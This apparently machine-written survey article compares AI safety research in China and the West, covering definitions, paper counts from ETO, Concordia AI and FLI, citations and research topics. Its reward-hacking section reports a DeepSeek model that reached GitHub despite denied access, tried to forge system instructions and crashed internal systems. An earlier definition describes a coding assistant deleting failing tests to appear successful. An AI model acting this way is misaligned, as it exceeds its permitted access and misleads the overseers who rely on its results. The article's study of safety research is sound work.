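# AI safety research and corporate alignment investment in China and the West

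## What counts as AI safety research, and who does it in China and the West

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Universities, companies, state bodies and nonprofits do it in China and in Western countries, chiefly the United States. People disagree about whether China does less of it than the West, and whether Chinese companies invest less in it. ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports claims that China is intrinsically less worried about AI risk and claims that it has recently embraced AI safety, and finds some evidence for each.

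Counts of Chinese AI safety research vary partly because they define the field differently. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a broad definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found that 12% of some 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an author at a Chinese organisation, or about 75 articles a month. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, counted only work on advanced models in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the preceding half-year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists only company research on extreme risks, including four papers since 2023 from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai combined. The counts also cover different periods and kinds of institution, so any one of them would be misleading on its own.

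### The terms

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals and values its developers or users intend. A medical classifier that fails on scans from an unfamiliar machine has a safety problem, but researchers would call it a lack of robustness rather than misalignment. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests so that its work appears to pass is misaligned, because it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Frontier AI safety is research on the most capable general-purpose models and the severe risks they may pose, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Alignment and frontier safety overlap, but many alignment papers use small models.

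Content safety means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. Every large developer does some of it. In China the limits include censorship rules, so one team may use much the same tools to block both forbidden remarks about the Communist Party and instructions for making explosives.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which blurs what counts as AI safety research. Concordia AI defines safety work as guarding against broadly harmful consequences of AI, including accidents and misuse, and security work as protecting AI systems from attack and compromise. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, therefore keeps both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the Chinese standards committee TC260 listed agent safety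 and AI guardrails alongside data security and personal information protection in its priorities for 2026.

A Chinese *anquan* department or budget may therefore contain a great deal of alignment work, or none, and excluding everything under the label would also be a mistake. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes a voluntary TC260 framework that lists loss of human control over advanced AI alongside bias and cybersecurity. It also describes Fangsheng, a test platform whose operators check models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and apparently also for demands by the model for rights of its own. The work under the label also changes over time. ChinAI notes that the first safety benchmark from Fangsheng's operators, in April 2024, had items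 on a model's appeal for power and hostility to humanity, whereas the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods.

### Three boundaries

Beyond the statistics, the boundary of AI safety research affects which researchers a society treats as experts and brings into political debate, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out.

ETO's definition is the widest of the three. *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world use with minimal adverse side effects. That covers robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. ETO leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, most public-policy research, purely philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and the use of AI against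 problems in other domains, such as crime. Because the research must focus on safety, an article on another subject does not count just because it includes a short impact assessment.

ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier, with the help of keyword rules, to label the rest. Human labellers often disagreed about what counts as safety research. According to ETO's *Documentation*, when a second person independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two labels agreed 75% of the time, while random yes-or-no guesses would agree half the time. The classifier adds further errors. About 73% of the articles it marked as safety research had the same label from human readers, and it found about 80% of those the readers had marked. It also works only on English titles and abstracts, and ETO warns that its coverage of Chinese journals is incomplete.

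Concordia AI's 2024 database includes papers on large general-purpose models and on AI models for scientific research, if the papers have a substantial Chinese contribution and are relevant to frontier safety. It sorts them into alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" (cyberattacks, misuse of science, deepfakes, watermarking) and monitoring, which includes evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It excludes papers on the data security of models, the protection of their weights, and autonomous weapons. Concordia AI acknowledges that limiting the database to these models leaves out many relevant papers on smaller ones, but it accepted this to get a list it could be confident in.

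The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, counts company publications as safety research if they are plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse. This count is one of the 37 indicators in its index. It includes work on interpretability, methods for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with severe harm. It excludes capability research, papers on hallucination, and model cards. Whether a publication is "plausibly helpful" is a judgement call, and Zach Stein-Perlman originally made most of these calls. He built the collection, up to July 2025, for a project monitoring AI companies. FLI extended it to May 2026 and added the entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral from its own searches.

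ETO is the only one of the three that applies the same rule to every country and every kind of institution. Concordia AI's list doesn't cover the West, so it can show growth in China but not how China compares with other countries. FLI compares China and the West directly, but it covers only nine companies, three of them Chinese.

### Five hard cases

None of the three organisations has ruled on the cases below, so the verdicts are based on their written rules. In a few cases, the opposite verdict would also be reasonable.

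| Case | ETO | Concordia AI | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit of a credit-scoring system | In | Out | Out |
| Study of a filter for political content in a chatbot's answers | Probably in | Out | Out |
| Paper on training from human feedback | In if alignment is the aim | In, for large models | Doubtful |
| Jailbreak benchmark for large models | In | In | In if it covers severe misuse |
| Reward-hacking passage in a capabilities report | Out | Probably out | Out |

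The fairness audit is the easy one to classify. ETO uses credit scoring as an example, reasoning that designers do not intend their systems to discriminate illegally. A credit model is not a frontier model, and its bias, however unjust, is not the large-scale harm that FLI has in mind. An audit of a large language model for the same bias would be more likely to fit Concordia AI's list.

Read literally, ETO's rule would include research on the political filter, which its designers may not have expected. ETO judges side effects by the intent of whoever built or deployed the system, and where nobody has stated the intent, it assumes that developers do not want illegal output. Some political statements are illegal in China, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from making them is about making an AI system perform its intended function. ETO would leave out a paper on using AI to police human users'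 posts, because that problem exists independently of AI. Concordia AI excludes the filter because it contrasts content security with frontier safety, but it is not entirely consistent, since its notable Chinese safety papers include FLAMES, a benchmark that tests models for Chinese values such as harmony along with ordinary harmlessness.

Training from human feedback is harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer, which makes it follow users' intentions more closely and also makes it a better product. Concordia AI treats improvements to the method as alignment work. ETO's rules favour alignment papers but count against those that rely on benchmark gains to make their case. FLI excludes capability research, which would probably rule out most ordinary papers on the method. Chinese and Western companies both publish many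 such papers, so the choice of definition can considerably change a count of safety research.

Definitions of AI safety research come closest to agreeing on benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Even then, it matters to FLI whether a benchmark's content bears on extreme risk. While a benchmark made up of insults would not, SALAD-Bench, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, does, because it has questions on biological and chemical harms and on cyberattacks.

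The last case distorts the counts the most. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, recalls the classic example of an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets for points. Chinese developers now report much more serious versions in the technical papers that accompany their models. DeepSeek described a model that reached the code-hosting site GitHub although other channels had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. This is relevant to AI control research, but none of the three totals includes it because it appears in a report about capabilities. FLI's paper count also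 leaves out Western companies' system cards, the documents that report a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, although FLI uses them as evidence elsewhere in the index.

### The organisations

Universities do much of the Chinese research. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Huang Minlie leads one of the main groups on the safety of language models, and a separate institute works on international AI governance. Yang Yaodong at Peking University has published on alignment and its social aspects. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research organisation, enters ETO's top ten when the ranking includes only highly cited safety articles.

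Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed institute that builds its own models, InternLM, and has a dedicated safety programme. According to ChinaTalk, it produced about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs the Fangsheng tests. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, is formally responsible for cybersecurity, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026, according to Concordia AI. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, which suggests how small this circle is. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025. In a separate study, the Carnegie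 Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, though it is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own.

The American research firm SemiAnalysis treated nine companies as China's leading AI developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies with many other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and StepFun are younger and concentrate on AI. Several of the nine release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

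In the West, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and all three have technical safety research teams. Meta, the owner of Facebook, develops the Muse models. xAI, the maker of Grok, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer and also releases open weights. The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test models and do research. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Among nonprofits besides FLI, the Center for AI Safety publishes benchmarks, and the MATS programme pairs new researchers with mentors, some of them from the companies. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which are their published rules for what to do when a model reaches a given level of danger.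 American universities, especially Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, produce a large share of the papers.

Some of these groups are hard to assign to a single country. Concordia AI's eleven key Chinese groups include Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory based in Beijing. They also include a ByteDance team whose safety research came from people working in the United States. Most paper counts use whole counting, which credits a joint paper in full to every country with an author on it, so Chinese-American collaborations raise both countries' totals.

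### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Even with the definition and the list of organisations settled, safety work can be measured by its inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are the money, staff and computing power that go into it. Outputs are its visible products, mainly papers and published test results. Outcomes are how the released models behave, such as whether they refuse to help someone build a bomb or whether they deceive their users.

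AI companies disclose little about what they invest in safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. Observers therefore rely on outputs such as published safety research, which FLI treats as a sign of meaningful investment. A steady stream of serious papers is good evidence that someone is funding the work, but the absence of papers is only weak evidence that no one is. Z.ai told FLI that it has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff working on jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, yet FLI counts no papers on extreme risks from the company. Some of the center's work may be compliance, which uses money and staff to meet legal requirements but is not research into unsolved problems.

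SemiAnalysis counted a Chinese model release only if it could match a specific published safety result to that model. This measures disclosure, so a release with a very poor score counts as much as one with an excellent score, and the measure leaves out a company that tests thoroughly in private. Outsiders can test a released model whether or not its developer publishes anything, but the results are a poor guide to spending because a developer can copy published safety methods without paying for the research behind them. FLI's overall grade averages across domains that mix all of these measures, which can diverge widely. Alibaba, for example, has four extreme-risk papers, yet FLI described its performance on safety benchmarks as stronger than expected.

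## How many safety papers each side publishes and how often they are cited

The best count of safety papers covering both China and the United States comes from ETO. Using a broad definition of safety research, it found that American organisations published about 1.75 times as many articles as Chinese ones from 2019 to 2024. But Chinese output grew so much faster that the two countries probably published similar numbers in 2024. Chinese output has also risen steeply under a narrower definition that includes only work on frontier models, but there is no comparable Western count.

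### How ETO counts an article

ETO starts from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, which it compiles from five sources, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large catalogues of research. The articles include working papers and preprints as well as journal and conference papers. The same paper often appears in several sources, so ETO merges records that match closely enough, such as two with the same title and author surnames, and dates the article by the earliest year among them.

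Two machine classifiers then screen the titles and abstracts. One identifies articles on AI and was trained on papers that their authors had already labelled by subject. The other is the safety classifier that ETO trained with hand-labelled articles and keyword rules. An article counts as AI safety research only if both classifiers select it.

The safety classifier wrongly includes some articles and misses others, but these errors largely cancel out in the totals. If the error rates from ETO's test hold for the whole database, the corrected total would be about 92% of the published one. The ratio between the two countries would stay the same unless the classifier is less accurate on one country's articles than on the other's.

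The restriction to articles with an English title or abstract matters more for China. ETO explains that Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications hard to get, so its database held relatively few of them anyway. A Chinese journal article with an English abstract can still count if one of the five sources covers the journal. The Chinese total is therefore a minimum in this respect, and the size of the shortfall is unknown.

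An article counts for the country of the organisation its author lists, whatever the author's nationality. Articles by a researcher from Wuhan who works at Carnegie Mellon count for the United States, and if she later moves to Tsinghua, only her new articles count for China. This matters because researchers born in China have played a crucial role in advancing American AI research, according to *AI entanglements*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Articles from Hong Kong may not count for China, because ETO warns that special administrative regions may appear separately from the country they belong to. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* does include work led by Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong.

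ETO uses whole counting for institutions as well as countries, so an article by two people at Carnegie Mellon and one at Tsinghua adds one to each university's total.

### The totals for 2019 to 2024

In the Emerging Technology Observatory's latest figures, the United States is well ahead of China, and China is well ahead of every other country. Highly cited articles in the table are the most-cited 10% of each year's safety articles.

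| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
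| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |

The shares look low partly because the world total, about 56,000 articles, includes those for which ETO has no country for any author. The ten largest countries together account for only 57% of the total, even though whole counting counts some articles more than once. Each country's real share must be somewhat higher than the table shows, and the ratio between two countries is more reliable than either share.

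Whole counting also makes the American lead look slightly smaller than it is. MERICS cites a database with 64,325 joint Chinese-American publications on AI from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times the number of British-American ones. There is no such figure for safety alone. But even if 1,000 of the safety articles were Chinese-American, splitting the credit for each one equally would lower the totals to 11,329 for the United States and 6,272 for China, and the ratio between them would rise only from 1.75 to 1.81.

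Comparing China with the West instead of the United States makes a much larger difference. Seven of the ten countries with the most articles are Western (the five in the table, plus France and Italy). Their totals add up to about 21,800, more than three times China's. The number of distinct Western articles is lower, since a paper from both Stanford and Oxford is counted twice, but no plausible correction would bring it near the Chinese figure.

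Carnegie Mellon published the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). Seven of the top ten institutions are American, including two companies, and the Technical University of Munich is the only one outside the United States and China. In ETO's earlier figures, for 2018 to 2023, the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the top ten only for highly cited articles. Tsinghua, in fifth place, was then the only institution outside the United States in the top ten for all articles. One more year of papers could hardly have changed the order that much, so better records of where authors work probably explain part of the change.

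### Estimating the figure for 2024

A six-year total doesn't show how much the balance changed during that period. The growth rates allow an estimate of the final year, although ETO gives no formula for them. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports that Chinese research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, grew 268% "since 2019". This rate most likely compares the number of articles in 2024 with that in 2019.

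On that reading, American output in 2024 was 1.66 times that of 2019, and Chinese output was 4.65 times. Suppose that each country grew by a constant percentage every year. If *a* is the number of articles in 2019 and *r* the yearly growth factor, the total for the six years is

*a* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴ + *r*⁵).

For the United States, *r*⁵ is 1.66, so *r* is about 1.107 and the sum in brackets is about 7.85. Dividing 11,829 by 7.85 gives about 1,510 articles in 2019, and multiplying that by 1.66 gives about 2,500 in 2024. For China, *r* is about 1.36 and the sum is about 14.8, which gives about 460 articles in 2019 and 2,130 in 2024. The United States would then have published 3.3 times as many articles as China in 2019 and 1.2 times as many in 2024.

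Growth is rarely that smooth, so it is worth checking how much depends on the assumption.

| Assumed path from 2019 to 2024 | American articles in 2024 | Chinese articles in 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of extra articles every year | 2,460 | 1,860 | 1.3 |
| The same percentage growth every year | 2,500 | 2,130 | 1.2 |
| No growth until 2022, then all of it in two years | 2,830 | 2,910 | 1.0 |

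The last path is extreme, but ETO observed an especially big jump in safety research worldwide in 2023, so the actual path may be closer to it than to the straight line. On any of these paths, the American lead in 2024 was far smaller than the 1.75 for the whole period. With constant percentage growth, Chinese output would have passed American output in 2025, which ETO's figures do not yet cover. This extrapolation would fail if either country's growth changed after 2024.

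ETO warns that its data for the latest years are incomplete because its sources take time to add new publications. If Chinese articles are added later than American ones, China's real growth was even faster than the data show. If American articles are added later, China's growth relative to the United States was slower than the data show.

### Why ETO's editions do not form a trend

ETO has published its safety figures for three overlapping periods, and anyone who lines them up will see an American collapse.

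| Period | Articles worldwide | American share | Chinese share | American share of highly cited | Chinese share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. The American share of global safety research did not halve within two years, and China's did not stay flat, though the figures could easily be read that way.

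The underlying records must have changed between editions. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but the newest edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so if the records had stayed the same, American organisations would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the newest edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

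ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* (2025) describes a new system for identifying each author's organisation and country. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected errors from the original data, and ETO warned that some publication counts would fall as a result. At about the same time, ETO removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7% of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the corrected affiliations are the likelier cause of the fall in the American count. ETO has not said how much of the fall in safety research the corrections explain.

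Some of the decline could still be real. Output has grown quickly in other countries, India most of all, which would lower the American share even if American output kept rising. When the American share fell from 40% to 30%, the Chinese share did not change and the European share fell only from 19% to 18%. The ten points must have gone to the rest of the world or to articles without a known country, and ETO's published shares do not show which.

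China's steady 12% is just as misleading. In the newest edition, which uses one set of records for all six years, Chinese output grew more than five times as fast as American output. It is reasonably safe to compare countries within an edition but not to compare one country's figures across editions, so a claim that the United States is losing ground should rest on the growth rates.

### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

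A count of safety papers measures how much work a country contributes, but not how much it cares about safety relative to its other AI work. A country with an enormous AI sector could publish many safety papers and still neglect the subject.

Semafor reported from ETO's data that between 2017 and 2021, 5% of about 172,600 American AI papers dealt with safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. These figures are out of date because the period ended before ChatGPT came out and ETO has since rebuilt the records behind them.

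Newer figures of the same kind are hard to find, but ETO's figures for other subjects are a partial substitute. Authors at Chinese organisations wrote or co-wrote 12% of the safety articles from 2019 to 2024, compared with 21% for authors at American organisations. In the same edition, ETO puts the Chinese share at 15% and the American share at 21% for articles on AI in medicine, and at 19% and 18% for those on autonomy. China was slightly ahead of the United States in autonomy and far behind it in safety, in the same database and under the same counting rules. Safety remains a small field everywhere. ETO's nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of all English-language AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in total, so safety accounts for just under 3%.

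China produces a small share of AI safety work despite its large share of AI research as a whole. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found that mainland China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. China has recently also held the largest share of high-impact AI publications.

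ETO's 12% and Hung's 36% are not directly comparable because they are calculated differently. Hung uses fractional counting, which splits the credit for a joint paper among its authors' countries, and Hung's shares cover only AI publications in OpenAlex with a known affiliation, roughly half the total. ETO's world total includes articles with no known affiliation. These differences affect the ratio between countries less. In Hung's data, China published more than 1.4 AI papers for every one from the United States and the European Union combined. In safety, even on the smooth-growth estimate for 2024, China published only about 0.85 papers for every one from the United States alone.

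An American AI paper is therefore still more likely than a Chinese one to be about safety, probably by a factor of at least 1.5. This could be wrong if much of China's lead in Hung's data comes from papers without an English title or abstract, which ETO leaves out. Otherwise the comparison favors China, because it compares Chinese AI research with that of two Western blocs but Chinese safety research with that of only one.

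China publishes nearly as many safety papers as the United States, and this count is the better guide to how much Chinese research could contribute to solving safety problems. Safety papers still make up a clearly smaller proportion of China's AI research, which is the better guide to its priorities.

### The narrow count of frontier safety papers

Most of ETO's articles have little to do with the most advanced models. Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety papers is much more relevant to the usual worries about losing control of AI. It includes preprints as well as published papers.

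Concordia AI's 2024 report required a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, a stricter test than ETO's, which requires only one author at a Chinese institution. A Stanford-led paper with one co-author at Tsinghua would count for China in ETO's figures but probably not in Concordia AI's. The stricter test better measures the work that Chinese groups initiate, although "substantial" leaves room for judgement.

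The report found an average of 6 frontier safety papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months, roughly 130 in all. ETO's figures, which use a broader definition, imply about 177 Chinese safety articles a month in 2024, so frontier work made up less than a tenth of the total. Accurate counts of Chinese safety research can therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on which definition they use.

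Output has risen sharply since then. Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026, along with an interactive website. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an American podcast on AI, went through the database after a trip to China that month. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he put the number at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026 and described this as a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023. The increase is eight- to tenfold when measured from the 6 a month in Concordia AI's earlier report.

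How impressive that is depends on how fast the field grew elsewhere. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) comes closest to a worldwide count of safety papers, narrowly defined. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It counted 2,328 papers on frontier safety and misalignment, excluding work on fairness, truthfulness, general reliability and capabilities. There were 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026. The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

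That is also close to a tenfold rise in three years. The two series are not exactly comparable, because conferences reject most submissions and accept papers months after they are finished, while Concordia AI's count includes preprints. Still, Chinese frontier safety research appears to have grown about as fast as the field, so the rise from 6 papers a month to more than 50 is not by itself evidence that China is catching up. The conference data do not separate countries, so they do not show how fast American work grew.

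No one has counted Western papers by Concordia AI's criteria. Labenz asked Claude and another AI system for a rough estimate of monthly output in the United States or the English-speaking world, and got a range of 50 to a few hundred papers, according to Cognitive Revolution. The West would be level with China at the low end of that range and several times ahead at the high end. Labenz concluded that the West leads by a multiple but not by an order of magnitude. He may well be right, but the estimate is too wide to support a ratio. He also said that the number of papers is not a great measure.

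The comparison is currently a guess, but a count would be fairly easy to produce. The classifications and code behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* are public, so someone could add the countries of the authors' organisations and count each side's safety papers under the same rule. The count would cover only three conferences.

Concordia AI also counted the groups that work steadily on frontier safety. It called a group "key" if at least one member was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the research, on three or more papers. It found 11 such groups in May 2024, down from 13 the previous October, though it had made its criteria stricter in the meantime. Five groups dropped out because they had published too little relevant work since 2023, four joined, and two at Tsinghua were merged into one entry because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. The number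 of papers more than doubled over roughly the same period, so at least some of the growth probably came from researchers who write on safety only occasionally.

Across the field as a whole, most frontier safety papers now come from outside the specialised organisations for which the West is known. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked safety papers for links to a list of dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The paper estimates that its check misses about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change this finding. China's lack of dedicated safety organisations may therefore reduce its paper count less than one would suppose.

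### Work that never becomes a paper

All of these counts leave out unpublished research and some research published in other forms. ETO notes that companies and armed forces may never write up their research, or may keep the results private. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not listed as a major contributor in ETO's first safety figures, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted that safety would one day be "mostly what we think about". Semafor also argued that large technology companies were publishing less after ChatGPT because their findings had become more commercially valuable.

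Much safety research also appears as blog posts, technical reports and workshop papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists this as an important limitation of its count, and ETO's database of scholarly articles has a similar gap. As a result, some topics barely appear. The conference count includes only 9 papers on AI control (methods for keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned) and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them).

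These omissions probably lower the West's count more than China's, since independent safety groups are mostly Western and often have no career reason to publish in journals. Their counterparts in China, as Cognitive Revolution observes, are mostly university staff on academic career tracks, who need to publish papers. The missing Chinese-language articles, however, lower China's count more. Nobody has measured either gap, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out. The language gap may well be larger in ETO's broad count, which includes much ordinary academic work on robustness and bias. For frontier safety, the missing blog posts and unpublished company research probably matter more.

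### Citations

The average American safety article has 48.1 citations and the average Chinese one 35.5, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Much of this gap may reflect the articles' age rather than greater American influence, since older articles have had more time to be cited.

Chinese articles are newer on average, and an article from 2024 has had five fewer years to be cited than one from 2019. Assuming the smooth growth described above, about 31% of Chinese articles date from 2024 and about 28% from the first three years, compared with 21% and 42% of American articles. The effect is extreme in India, where output grew faster than in any other country in the table and articles average only 13 citations. Age cannot fully explain the differences in citations, because Australia's output grew faster than that of the United States and its articles are cited more on average.

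The count of highly cited articles is a fairer test because ETO picks the top tenth separately for each year, so an article from 2024 is compared only with others from 2024. The United States has 1,643 of these articles and China has 916, a ratio of 1.8, which is almost the same as the ratio for all articles. American and Chinese safety articles are almost equally likely to reach the top tenth, at 13.9% and 13.5%. The rate is 12.7% for Britain, 10.2% for Germany and 4.3% for India.

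Joint papers may inflate this result. If papers with both Chinese and American authors are cited unusually often, whole counting raises both countries' success rates because each gets full credit, and the totals don't show how well purely Chinese papers do.

The United States keeps an advantage among highly cited articles, where its papers average 235.3 citations and China's average 171.8. Without these articles, the averages are about 18 and 14, so most of the gap between the overall averages of 48.1 and 35.5 comes from a small number of very famous papers. The pattern is even clearer for individual universities. Tsinghua has more highly cited safety articles than any other institution, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, and they make up about a quarter of its safety output. But Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 365.7 citations, while Tsinghua's average 162.9. Some of this gap may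 again be due to age, because the yearly cut-off determines which articles count as highly cited but does not adjust for how long they have had to collect citations.

Language also biases the citation figures. ETO counts a citation only if both articles are in its database, so it misses a citation of a Tsinghua paper in a Chinese-language journal if none of its sources covers that journal. American papers lose such citations too, but presumably fewer. Hung adds that citation numbers reflect the size of a field, its citation habits and the visibility of the people publishing in it, and therefore treats them as a sign of influence, not quality.

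Western safety research seems to be more visible than Chinese safety research. When Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, speakers credited the Western nonprofits Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research in their slides, as well as the British government's institute. A paper from Shanghai AI Lab cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a Western research agenda, in its opening paragraph. Cognitive Revolution found little Western attention to Chinese work and no English-language coverage of the launch. This is one visitor's impression, but if it is typical, Western papers are cited in both communities, while Chinese papers depend more on citations from within China.

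The Chinese groups do well on prizes and reputation, another measure of quality. In 8 of the 11 groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024, at least one senior safety author had received a best-paper award or nomination at a top conference, or ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would be good. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the honours covered whole careers and the researchers may have earned them for work unrelated to safety.

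The Center for AI Safety listed a paper from ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The paper is about unlearning, which means removing unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a model after training. The team's safety researchers worked in the United States, however, so the listing is only weak evidence about research done in China.

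## Which safety problems researchers in each country study

Chinese and Western researchers work on largely the same safety problems but divide their effort differently. In 2024, training models to do what people want was the largest topic both in Chinese frontier safety papers and at the leading Western companies. Western researchers have published more on interpretability and unfair bias, while Chinese groups started studying the safety of interacting AI agents early. These contrasts are less exact than the paper totals because the counts use different categories.

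### Topics in Chinese frontier safety papers

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI sorted Chinese papers from April 2023 to May 2024 by topic. Alignment was the most common topic, and interpretability made up a much smaller share than the other main topics. Its share was small partly because Concordia AI focused on large models, while much interpretability research uses small ones.

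Many of the alignment papers went beyond refining standard training from human feedback. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and a partner institute built a library of safety guidelines and attached them to a model's inputs. A Tianjin University group studied whether developers can control a model's values across languages, and a Fudan University group used an evolutionary method to make agents follow social norms. Concordia AI also counted unlearning as alignment. Work on robustness was already strong, and researchers had published many papers on watermarking and deepfake detection. Evaluations were moving from toxicity and bias toward more severe risks. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, tested models for power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems.

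Interpretability has since become more common in Chinese safety research, as Cognitive Revolution also observes, though how much more common is unclear. Two issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #19* and *AI Safety in China #23*, together list 20 Chinese papers from the first quarter of 2025 and from June to September 2025. At least seven examine what happens inside a model, four concern agents, and three concern hazardous chemistry or biology. The editors chose papers they found interesting, so seven in 20 is not an estimate of interpretability's share. But the 2024 report, which described dozens of papers, included only two examples of interpretability research.

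State testing bodies have had different priorities from the researchers. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks in a report that *AI Safety in China #24* summarises. CAICT found that the methods overlap, but that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The gap may be narrowing, because CAICT's second benchmark, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. However, CAICT's first results that year covered only agents running on users' own devices, and it has announced tests for only part of the new list.

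### Topics in Western research

The most detailed breakdown of Western company research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), is now somewhat old. It covers the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the single category that fits it best. The table shows its results beside Concordia AI's findings for China from about the same time.

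| Topic | Share of the 80 Western company papers | Chinese frontier safety papers by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Part of alignment, the largest category |
| Interpretability | 24% | Scarce |
| Robustness | 13% | Strong |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Growing attention to severe risks |
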